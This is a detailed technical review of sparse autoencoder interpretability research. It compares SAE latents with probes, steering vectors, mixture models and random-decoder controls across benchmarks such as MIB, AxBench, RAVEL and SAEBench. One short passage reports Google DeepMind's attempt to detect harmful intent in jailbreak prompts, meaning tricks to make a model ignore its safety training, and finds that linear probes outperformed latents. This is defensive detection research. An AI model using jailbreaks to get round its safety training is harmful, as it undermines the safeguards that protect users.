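2. Gradient descent adjusts the centres, directions, noise levels and region sizes to make the observed states as probable as possible. It uses no labels.
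3. For a new state, the method computes the probability that it belongs to each region:

$$r_k(h) = \frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k,\, W_kW_k^\top + \Psi)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_j,\, W_jW_j^\top + \Psi)}$$

4. It then estimates the state's position along the local directions of the likely regions.

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of states in region $k$, $\Psi$ contains the noise variances, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density. For example, if two equally common regions in one dimension are centred at 0 and 4, each with variance 1, a state at 1 belongs to the region around 0 with probability $1/(1 + e^{-4})$, or about 0.98.

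A swap can change the region, the position within it, or both. Suppose the first input's state is $(4.5, 0.8)$, in a region centred on $(4, 1)$, and the second input's state is in a region centred on $(-2, 3)$. Swapping only the region moves the first state to $(-1.5, 2.8)$, which keeps its offset of $(0.5, -0.2)$ from the centre. If regions correspond to continents and offsets to everything else about a city, this swap changes only the continent.

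Shafran and colleagues used a learned mask to choose what to swap, as MIB does for latents. These are the best-layer scores on MIB's tasks:

| Network and variable | Latents | Principal components | Mixture | Neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 71.7 | 70.0 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 58.9 | 56.0 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 56.1 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
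| Gemma, answer position | 64.9 | 77.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 70.6 | 74.0 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 56.8 | 57.0 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 57.6 | 54.0 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 65.6 | 74.3 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beats the latents in all eight comparisons and the neurons in five. It comes within two points of DAS, or beats it, on continent in both networks and on country and language in Llama. On answer position it trails DAS by 12 points in one network and 21 in the other. Shafran and colleagues argue that autoencoders are limited by the assumption that a concept is a single direction with the same meaning everywhere. On this view, a method that allows for local structure can learn good features without labels.

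Their control experiment doesn't clearly support this explanation. They fitted a single factor analysis, which has one set of directions for the whole space, and it scored the same as the mixture on cities, so local structure wasn't needed there. On answer position, the single analysis scored only 35 per cent in both networks, about what an edit with no effect would score. But it had 25 or 50 directions in total, while the mixture had that many in each of 100 or 250 regions, so the low score could come from having fewer directions or from lacking local structure. Neurons and principal components also use one set of directions for the whole space, and on answer position both did about as well as the mixture in Gemma and better in Llama.

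The training data also differed. Shafran and colleagues fitted these mixtures to states from the benchmark's training prompts and reported the best of several settings, while the public autoencoders were trained on general text. Makelov and colleagues' autoencoders also did much better when trained on sentences from the task.

It also isn't clear how much of the mixture's city scores comes from the swap, because Shafran and colleagues' results don't include a score for the unedited network. In Llama, the mixture scores 80 per cent on continent at the first layer and stays at 81 or 82 from layer 14 to the last. The mask on neurons peaks at 78 in the middle layers and falls to 65 at the last one, close to the score of a random subspace. By then there should be little left to swap at the tested tokens, and an edit with no effect would produce a constant score over the final layers, as the mixture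 does. The mixture's scores come from the validation data, where the unedited network might score higher than on the benchmark's test data. If the swap has little effect, that would also explain why the single factor analysis did equally well.

The answer-position results don't have this problem. In Gemma, the mixture's score jumps from 36 per cent at layer 16 to 80 at layer 17, and the scores for masks on neurons and principal components rise sharply at the same layer. Restricting the mask to the regions' centres halved the mixture's score to 39 per cent, so the swap depended on the local directions. On this variable, mixtures and principal components beat the public autoencoders by five to 15 points with the same kind of supervised mask, so a lack of labels can't explain the difference, as in Chang and colleagues' experiment. Training an autoencoder on the same prompts would show whether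 the difference comes from the general text used to train the public ones.

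## Detecting and steering known concepts: comparison with probes and steering vectors

A dictionary that isolates attributes poorly might still work well for easier tasks. A latent could show whether a text concerns Japan (detection) or push the network to write about Japan (steering), even if changing it also disturbs other facts. Both tasks have simple alternatives. For detection, researchers can train an ordinary probe. For steering, they can compute a steering vector from labelled texts and add it to the network's states while it writes, or ask for the topic in the prompt.

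### Detection in 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compares latents with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Some tasks are simple, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, and others are hard, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. The main experiments use Gemma Scope autoencoders and the layer 20 state of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text.

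The latent probe is a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differ most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The five alternatives are logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all applied to the whole state. The score, AUC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

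Trying many latent probes and reporting the best test score would overstate the autoencoder's performance. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose a method for each task as a practitioner would have to, before seeing the test data. They picked the method with the highest score on separate validation examples and recorded its test score. They did this first with only the ordinary probes available, then with the latent probes as well. With plenty of balanced data, they chose a latent probe for 14 of the 113 tasks in the second round, and the average test score was slightly lower than in the first.

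They had hoped that latents would help more when good training data were lacking, because a probe with a few meaningful inputs has fewer ways to fit accidents of the sample. They tried four such conditions:

| Condition | What they varied | Result for latent probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent "yes" examples | No average gain |
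| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Worse on average than logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with translated or altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation examples don't resemble the test examples, so the comparison is directly between one latent probe and logistic regression.

In one of the shifted tasks, a latent that seemed from English text to represent living rooms in general turned out to be narrower. It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

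Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a slight advantage for latents on a single dataset, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled latents this way, the share of tasks on which latent probes beat ordinary last-token probes rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. The share fell to 8.7 per cent when they gave the ordinary probes a comparable improvement by having them learn how to weight the tokens. These percentages correspond to one, nine and four wins out of 46 tasks, but the paper describes a sample of 60, so the exact rates are uncertain. *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that latents repeatedly looked promising until the researchers had worked hard enough on the baseline.

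Latents do better when compared with single neurons. In one SAEBench test, Karvonen and colleagues choose the latent whose activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, then train a classifier on that latent alone. Every autoencoder clearly beat the same procedure applied to single coordinates of the residual stream, which scored 0.65. Individual latents therefore match human concepts better than the network's own coordinates do. This closer match doesn't help an ordinary probe, because it can already combine all the coordinates into any direction.

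### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Latents did worse than linear probes, and partly for this reason the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

The prompts contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training, and the test used new jailbreaks. According to *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on the project, the team expected a probe with few latents to pick up fewer accidental cues from the training prompts and so generalise better. But ordinary probes were almost perfect, leaving latents little room to do better. The result is good evidence against using latents for this task, but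 weaker evidence about tasks on which ordinary probes generalise badly.

### AxBench: detection and steering on the same concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests detection and steering together. It uses two layers from each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B models, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts come from Neuronpedia, a website with descriptions of latents that a language model wrote based on the texts that activate them, so each concept has a latent that is supposed to represent it.

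The supervised methods learn each concept from 144 examples. In half, a language model has worked the concept into its answer to an ordinary instruction, and the other half are answers without it. The detection test also includes harder negatives, in which an ambiguous word appears in the wrong sense.

The simplest steering vector is the difference in means. If $\bar h_+$ is the average state on texts with the concept and $\bar h_-$ the average on texts without it, then

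$$w = \bar h_+ - \bar h_-, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha w$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. To steer with a latent, Wu and colleagues use its decoder direction as $w$. For each concept and method, they try 14 strengths on five instructions and test the best one on five others.

A language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

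$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and an answer with a zero for any of the three gets 0. An edit that makes the network repeat "Japan" endlessly therefore earns nothing. The averages over the four layers were:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
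| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains a single direction for both detection and steering. For detection, "prompting" means asking a language model whether the concept is present.

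Latents scored poorly at detection mostly because of their descriptions. Using the labelled examples to choose a latent from the same dictionary raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the supervised methods. But a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 without using the network's internals, so a high score on this test is little evidence of what the network represents.

Better detection did not improve steering. Latents chosen with labels detected concepts better than latents chosen for their matching descriptions, but steered slightly worse. The contrast was larger for linear probes, which were among the best detectors but steered worse than either kind of latent. The difference in means beat latents at both detection and steering, though its lead in steering was small compared with the gap between either method and prompting.

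AxBench's steering score also leaves out most of what a test of isolation measures. The score drops if an edit ruins the answer, but an answer can still get full marks if an edit meant to add Japan also adds sushi or changes the tense.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, reply that AxBench steered with the wrong latents. They distinguish latents that respond to something in the input from latents that promote particular words in the output. To tell them apart, they project a latent's decoder direction onto the network's vocabulary and list the 20 highest-scoring tokens.

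A latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they strongly boost the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that now ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$, they compute

$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

and subtract the value of $P$ without the boost. For a token near the top of the ranking the first factor is almost 1, so the score is roughly the rise in the token's probability.

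Few latents have both a high input score and a high output score. One latent in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 for words like "primary" and an output score near zero. Steering with it had no visible effect until the text broke down into repetitions of "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering with a latent in layer 22 that had an output score of 0.81 for "hair" produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair in a crowd. High input scores are common in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third.

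Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with a high output score:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, in the repeat, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
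| Prompting, in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement from better selection, which overstates the effect of selection. At layer 31, three-quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470 appeared in the repeat before any filtering. They suggest that a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge may explain that part of the rise. At layer 20, the filter accounts for most of the rise, but only at the strictest threshold, since the three looser ones gave between 0.325 and 0.373.

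The filter also seems to change which concepts are included in the average, because AxBench pairs each concept with one latent and discarding the latent removes its concept. The scores for ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting still cover every concept, including ones that may be harder to steer. In a separate sample of latents from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 already discarded about 60 per cent. The experiment shows that researchers can use the output score to find latents that steer well, but not that they will find one for a particular concept they need.

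Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, make the stronger claim that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. They replace Neuronpedia's descriptions with tags that users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, had attached to their posts. The method has four steps:

1. For each post and latent, compute the share of tokens on which the latent is active, and predict that the post has a given tag if the share exceeds a threshold.
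2. Score each pairing of a latent with a tag by a version of F1 that allows for how common the tag is, using the best threshold.
3. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with low output scores.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs and steer with them.

At several of the 11 sites Jørgensen and Hansen used, steering with these latents matched LoRA, which scored about 0.6 on this network in AxBench. Prompting was still better. A sample of 100 latents with their original descriptions scored about the same as in AxBench, so a more lenient test doesn't explain the improvement. Tuning the steering strength separately for each concept doesn't explain it either. Jørgensen and Hansen present this tuning as a difference from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues describe doing the same in AxBench.

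More surprisingly, the output score hardly mattered. Without it, the pipeline picks latents purely by what they detect, and they still steered well. This seems to contradict AxBench, where choosing latents with labelled examples didn't help. The results probably differ because AxBench fixes the concept first and takes the best available latent, however poor, while Jørgensen and Hansen keep the 50 best matches from all combinations of latents and tags. Their concepts were also easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. Their results show that the dictionary contains latents that people can label correctly and steer with. AxBench is still the more relevant test for a concept chosen in advance.

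A concept may also need more than one latent. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds, across several tasks and steering methods, that choosing the latents with the highest correlation scores is not the best option. Latents close in direction to a probe steered about equally well, which suggests that the dictionary had split one concept among them.

### Removing a concept: SAEBench's two probe-based tests

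Steering can hide the splitting of a concept across several latents, because adjusting one or two of them may be enough to change the output. Karvonen and colleagues designed two tests that set latents to zero instead. If a concept is spread over 50 latents and the researcher finds and zeroes only 20, the other 30 will still carry it.

Spurious correlation removal starts with a biased probe. Suppose that in the training texts every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. A probe trained to tell the professions apart will rely partly on gender. The test then goes as follows:

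1. Find the latents most relevant to gender and set a fixed number of them to zero, usually 20.
2. Decode the result and apply the biased probe to it without retraining.
3. Measure the probe's accuracy at recognising professions when gender no longer gives the answer away.

If the latents contain all the gender signal and none of the profession signal, accuracy should rise sharply. It will stay low if the edit leaves some of the gender signal in place or also removes information about the profession.

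Targeted probe perturbation extends the idea to several classes. The researchers train one probe for each class, find the latents most relevant to it, and set those latents to zero. Suppose that removing the latents for "nurse" lowers accuracy by 30 points for the nurse probe and by 2 points each for the professor and surgeon probes. The latents then separate the classes well. If all three probes lose 30 points, either the dictionary does not separate the professions or the chosen latents encode information that all three probes use.

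Both tests favoured Matryoshka autoencoders at the usual levels of sparsity. On spurious correlation removal, most other designs got worse as their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Karvonen and colleagues checked whether this was only because 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary, but the decline remained when they removed more latents. This is the expected result if ordinary dictionaries lose their general latents as they grow. The Matryoshka advantage on this test did not appear in the much smaller Pythia 160M, perhaps because that network represents professions and gender less clearly.

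Targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal are built on the same idea, but their best scores came at different levels of sparsity. Dictionaries with more than 400 active latents per state scored best on targeted probe perturbation, as they do on RAVEL, but not on spurious correlation removal.

Both tests are fast because they need only the autoencoder and stored states, and don't run the language model on an edited state. But a probe may detect information that the network doesn't use, so a good score isn't evidence that editing those latents would selectively change the network's answers.

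### Separate effects and selective effects

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller and colleagues found that increasing the activation of a latent for one concept often changed unrelated concepts too. They generated about 380,000 labelled sentences with a grammar that covers two voices, two tenses, three sentiments and four subject areas. They could also make two values, such as science and positive sentiment, occur together more often to see when a method starts to confuse them. They compared several autoencoder designs, including sparse shift autoencoders, which train on the differences between pairs of states, and used linear probes as the supervised reference.

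Probes detected the concepts best until the correlation between two concepts reached about 0.9. Classifiers could also recover the concepts almost perfectly from the autoencoders' latents, but they usually needed about ten latents per concept before their accuracy levelled off.

To measure steering, Mueller and colleagues took the latent that correlated best with each value, set it to five times its highest normal activation, and recorded how the log-odds of every value changed according to probes on the last layer. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change in value $j$ after steering the latent for value $i$, then

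$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ij}|}$$

where $j$ runs over the values of the other three concepts. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the network, the autoencoder and the correlation in the training data. The side effects together were therefore larger than the intended effect. But the sum covers seven to nine other values, so an average side effect was roughly 15 to 50 per cent as large as the intended one. The most selective latents did better, with a score of 1.29 in one case.

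One possible explanation is that latents interfere with one another inside the network. To test this, Mueller and colleagues steered two latents at once and compared the combined effect with the sum of their separate effects. The combined effect matched the sum almost exactly, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 to 1.00. They call such latents disjoint and conclude that operating in separate subspaces does not make latents selective.

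An invented example shows how both results can hold:

| What the researcher steers | Change in "science" | Change in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Latent for "science" | +3 | +1 |
| Latent for "positive" | +2 | +4 |
| Both | +5 | +5 |

The effects add perfectly, but each latent still changes both concepts. Additivity also doesn't require separate subspaces. If the rest of the network were linear, two latents with the same direction would pass the test. The experiment is therefore good evidence that interactions don't cause the side effects, but weaker evidence that the latents occupy separate parts of the state.

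The size of the side effects is less certain, because five times the highest normal activation is an extreme edit and a smaller one might be more selective. The main selectivity scores also cover three autoencoder designs but no supervised method, so they can't show how much of the entanglement comes from the autoencoders and how much was already in the networks.

### Discovering concepts instead of acting on them

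In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng and colleagues (2025) accept that latents may be worse than the alternatives at detecting and steering known concepts, but argue that autoencoders should be used to discover unknown ones instead. Probing and steering start with a concept that a person supplies, whereas discovery is supposed to produce the concept. For example, a researcher might look for whatever biases a model's decisions, or for unknown features of patients' records that predict their health. On this view, poor results against probes are not a reason to avoid using autoencoders for discovery.

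The first half of the argument fits the evidence well, since probes, fine-tuning and prompts outperformed latents in most of the comparisons above. The second half needs separate evidence, because the fact that latents performed worse on one task does not show that they are good at another.

Kantamneni and colleagues report two small discoveries. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one latent's activations conflicted with many of the labels, and the sentences involved often did look ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models later classified a quarter of the labels as wrong. In a dataset of human and machine-written texts, a latent that responded mainly to punctuation predicted whether a human or a machine wrote the text with an AUC of 0.82. The machine-written texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space.

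Both findings were new to the researchers, who made them by looking at latents, but they then found that logistic regression would have revealed both. One classifier also flagged the mislabelled sentences, and the other responded most to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text. Latents may still have an advantage when a dataset has several flaws, because a dictionary gives many directions to interpret while an ordinary classifier gives only one.

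Discovery also depends on accurate descriptions of the latents, and several results suggest that these descriptions are often wrong. In AxBench, latents chosen by their descriptions detected concepts far less well than latents chosen with labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Labelled examples expose such an error immediately, but a researcher looking for unknown concepts has none and must catch it in other ways, such as writing new texts that fit the description and checking whether the latent activates.

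Once a researcher has found a concept through a latent and the description has been checked, the concept is known, and the researcher can collect labelled examples of it to train a probe or a steering vector. On AxBench's figures, these would usually detect or steer the concept better than the latent.

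## Checking the test itself: random dictionaries, noise and synthetic ground truth

A good score supports a dictionary only if a dictionary that learned nothing would score lower. Researchers can check this by running the same tests on autoencoders with random parts, or by training autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they know. They can also repeat a test to see how much its score changes by chance.

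### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ordinary autoencoders alongside three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: every latent keeps its random starting direction, and only the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
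- Frozen encoder: the encoder weights stay random, so training can change only the latents' thresholds and the decoder.

The experiments used layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents, and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, with 131,072. Each autoencoder was trained on 500 million tokens of web text. The paper reports that the restricted versions match fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting a concept with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and on RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72).

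Those figures come from different baselines. The table shows the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 active latents per state:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
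| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The detection score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, while the RAVEL score of 0.73 and the interpretability score come from the soft-frozen decoder. No single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on every measure.

The interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict which texts activate a latent from a short description of it. Like the probe scores, it depends only on the encoder. Chanin confirmed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope autoencoder among its latents, which left both the probe and interpretability scores unchanged. A frozen decoder is therefore a weak control for these measures, because the encoder has still trained freely. The frozen encoder is a better control, and it did worse, with only about 30 per cent of its latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability.

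Even so, its probe score of 0.64 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. Chanin similarly found that an autoencoder with random weights scored 0.74 when the probe could use five latents, compared with 0.86 for the original.

On RAVEL, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons with restricted versions. Six of the ten exceptions involve the soft-frozen decoder. The other four are the remaining JumpReLU baselines at layer 19, where the test could hardly have shown a difference. At that layer and in Llama, every autoencoder, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53, about what an edit with no effect would score.

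### What a soft-frozen decoder can learn

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder can't have learned meaningful directions. For any given feature, they calculate a probability below $10^{-315}$ that one of the 73,728 latents starts close enough to reach it. This rules out an exact match but leaves room for a partial one. At the limit, a latent's direction has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

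where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any unit vector at right angles to it. Training can choose $u$ freely. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with a given feature, so a cosine of 0.6 represents a lot of learning.

Several such latents can also do together what one can't. Suppose ten latents share the same $u$ and are equally active. Their learned parts add up to $6u$, while their random parts point in different directions and add up to a length of only about $0.8\sqrt{10} \approx 2.5$. The cosine between their sum and $u$ is then

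$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{6^2 + 2.5^2}} \approx 0.92$$

A mask that swaps all ten would move the state almost exactly along $u$. Nobody has checked whether the soft-frozen autoencoders work this way, but the calculation shows that their RAVEL score doesn't have to come from random directions.

A further experiment fits this reading. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which limits the learned part to 0.31, the RAVEL score fell only to 0.68. It was 0.56 when the decoder was frozen at the same kind of starting directions. A small amount of learning therefore recovered about three-quarters of the difference between the frozen and fully trained decoders. Part of that gain may come from better reconstruction, because SAEBench's version of RAVEL replaces the state with the decoded latents.

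Korznikov and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call lazy training. An autoencoder may reduce its error mainly by making small adjustments to random directions. In one JumpReLU autoencoder, most directions had moved little after 5 per cent of training, when the autoencoder already explained 80 per cent of the variance. This doesn't show that the directions stayed close to where they started for the rest of training. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests and don't conclude that sparse autoencoders have failed.

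### The same control on name completion

In the 2024 preprint of their name-completion study, Makelov and colleagues had already trained ReLU autoencoders on task sentences with the decoder directions frozen at their random starting values. Edits with these autoencoders worked much worse than edits with ordinary task-trained ones, and about as badly as edits with autoencoders trained on general web text.

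This conflicts less with the RAVEL result than it seems to. The matching baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' study is the frozen decoder, whose RAVEL score also fell well below that of the trained autoencoder, from 0.72 to 0.55. Only the soft-frozen decoder kept up, and Makelov and colleagues didn't test one. The two tests also differ in ways that could affect how well random directions do:

| | Name completion | RAVEL, as in SAEBench |
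|---|---|---|
| Latents changed | 2, 4 or 6 | Any number |
| How the test selects them | Afresh for each sentence, using the target state | One mask per attribute, trained on labelled swaps |
| Autoencoder's training text | Task sentences | General web text |
| Size of dictionary | 1,024 latents for 64 dimensions | 73,728 latents for 2,304 dimensions |
| Reconstruction error | Kept | Dropped |

The limit on the number of latents is probably the most important difference. Makelov and colleagues impose it because editing is trivial when a state is a dense sum of random features and the researcher can change many of them. In the calculation above, ten soft-frozen latents together have a cosine of 0.92 with the learned direction, but two reach only about 0.73. A limit of two would therefore favour a dictionary that captures the direction in a single latent.

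The effect of sparsity in the two tests supports this explanation. *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task*, a 2024 follow-up to the preprint, reports that sparsity correlated with edit quality more strongly than reconstruction measures did. But in SAEBench, RAVEL scores generally rose as more latents became active, which gives an unrestricted mask more latents to choose from.

The trained mask also had about ten times as many on/off choices as training examples, if Korznikov and colleagues used SAEBench's usual 7,000. The search in the name-completion test, by contrast, doesn't select latents by testing which ones produce the right answer.

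The role of the training text is harder to judge. The name-completion study doesn't show that autoencoders trained on general text are no better than random directions, because the frozen versions had encoders trained on the task, which may have compensated for their random decoders. A fair comparison would freeze the decoder of an autoencoder trained on general text. Korznikov and colleagues did this for RAVEL, and the learned directions were clearly better.

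Some of that advantage could still come from reconstruction, since the frozen decoder explained only 57 per cent of the variance. Reconstruction can't explain all of it, because the frozen encoder explained even less variance and scored higher on RAVEL. The name-completion experiment avoids this problem because it adds every edit to the true state, but its frozen control covers only ReLU autoencoders that the researchers hadn't tuned much. In the ICLR version, Makelov and colleagues found gated and TopK autoencoders much better at editing, so the gap between learned and random directions may be larger for those designs.

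The most informative next experiment would be to run RAVEL on the soft-frozen autoencoders while limiting the number of latents swapped and keeping the reconstruction error. If these autoencoders still matched the trained ones, the case against the test would be much stronger.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on artificial states with 100 dimensions, which they generated from 3,200 random directions $f_i$:

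$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 when feature $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. About 20 features were active at a time. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the true number of features and about how many were active at a time. For each feature, the researchers found the latent with the closest direction.

When all features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. In the BatchTopK dictionary, only three of the 3,200 features had a match with cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its limit applies to each state separately, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

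In a more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones.

These percentages count every feature equally, however often it occurs. In this experiment, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all activations, and the most common 43 per cent for almost 99 per cent. A dictionary that misses most features can therefore still describe much of a typical state. Success with a common known variable, such as country, is thus little evidence about rare features.

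The artificial states also seem more crowded than real ones. Each mixes 20 features into 100 dimensions, whereas the Gemma autoencoders used 160 latents for 2,304 dimensions. TopK still recovered the features almost perfectly. But its advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where restricted TopK autoencoders were again competitive with the fully trained one.

The features in this test occur independently, which is unrealistic. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with related features. With 100 active latents, the average best cosine similarity between true and learned features was 0.83 for TopK and between 0.38 and 0.50 for the other three designs. All four explained at least 84 per cent of the variance, so good reconstruction again did not show whether a dictionary had found the right features.

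### The audit of SAEBench

Chanin audited six of SAEBench's measures in three ways. The first was to run each test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. If the scores have standard deviation $s$, single runs on two autoencoders show a reliable difference only when their scores differ by more than

$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2}\; s \approx 3.93\, s$$

where 2.78 is the critical value for a standard deviation estimated from five runs.

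The second check used SynthSAEBench, which has 16,384 features. Some of them form hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only when a more general one is. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on it, measured how well their directions matched the true features, and calculated the rank correlation between this match and each benchmark score. The third check used autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B and tested whether the scores rose during training and whether they distinguished between different autoencoders.

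The results for the tests of separation were:

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true quality | During training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.039 | −0.03 | Rises |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 | +0.60 | Falls |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | +0.65 | Falls for two of four autoencoders |
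| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 | Falls |
| RAVEL, disentangle | 0.706 | 0.004 | Not testable | Rises |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.075 | Not testable | Nearly flat |
| RAVEL, isolation | 0.736 | 0.071 | Not testable | Nearly flat |

Chanin recommends against using targeted probe perturbation or spurious correlation removal to evaluate autoencoders. With 10 latents, a difference in targeted probe perturbation scores is reliable only if it is larger than the score itself. Chanin also built a perfect dictionary from the true features and their exact activations, and it scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders.

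Another control used features so rare that the autoencoders weren't expected to learn them. A good measure shouldn't give a dictionary a higher score for separating features it doesn't have. Yet with 10 latents, targeted probe perturbation correlated more strongly with true quality for these features (+0.42) than for the ones the dictionaries should contain (−0.03).

Artificial data can't show that the measures fail in the same way on language models, but the falling scores come from autoencoders trained on Gemma, which is a language model. Together, these results weaken one of the arguments for Matryoshka autoencoders in SAEBench, their good results on both tests. They also cast doubt on the evidence that ordinary dictionaries separate concepts less well as they grow.

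RAVEL's disentangle score did much better, and Chanin recommends reporting it. It varied by only 0.001, even though the two scores it averages, cause and isolation, each had a standard deviation of almost 0.02. This is possible only if one rises almost exactly as much as the other falls. That probably happens because the mask settles on a stronger edit in some runs and a weaker one in others.

Separate cause and isolation scores are still worth reporting, but they need several runs. At the largest size, the BeFOND autoencoder of Vafaii and colleagues scored about 0.08 higher than BatchTopK on each, which is slightly more than the smallest reliable difference. Its disentangle score was 0.079 higher, a difference much larger than the noise.

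Smaller differences between designs are less trustworthy, because retraining an autoencoder also changes its score. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants with three seeds each. The choice of variant accounted for 25 per cent of the variation in the disentangle score, the training seed for 26 per cent, and changes during training for the rest. The best variant also depended on the seed. A lead of a few thousandths on RAVEL therefore doesn't establish that one design is better.

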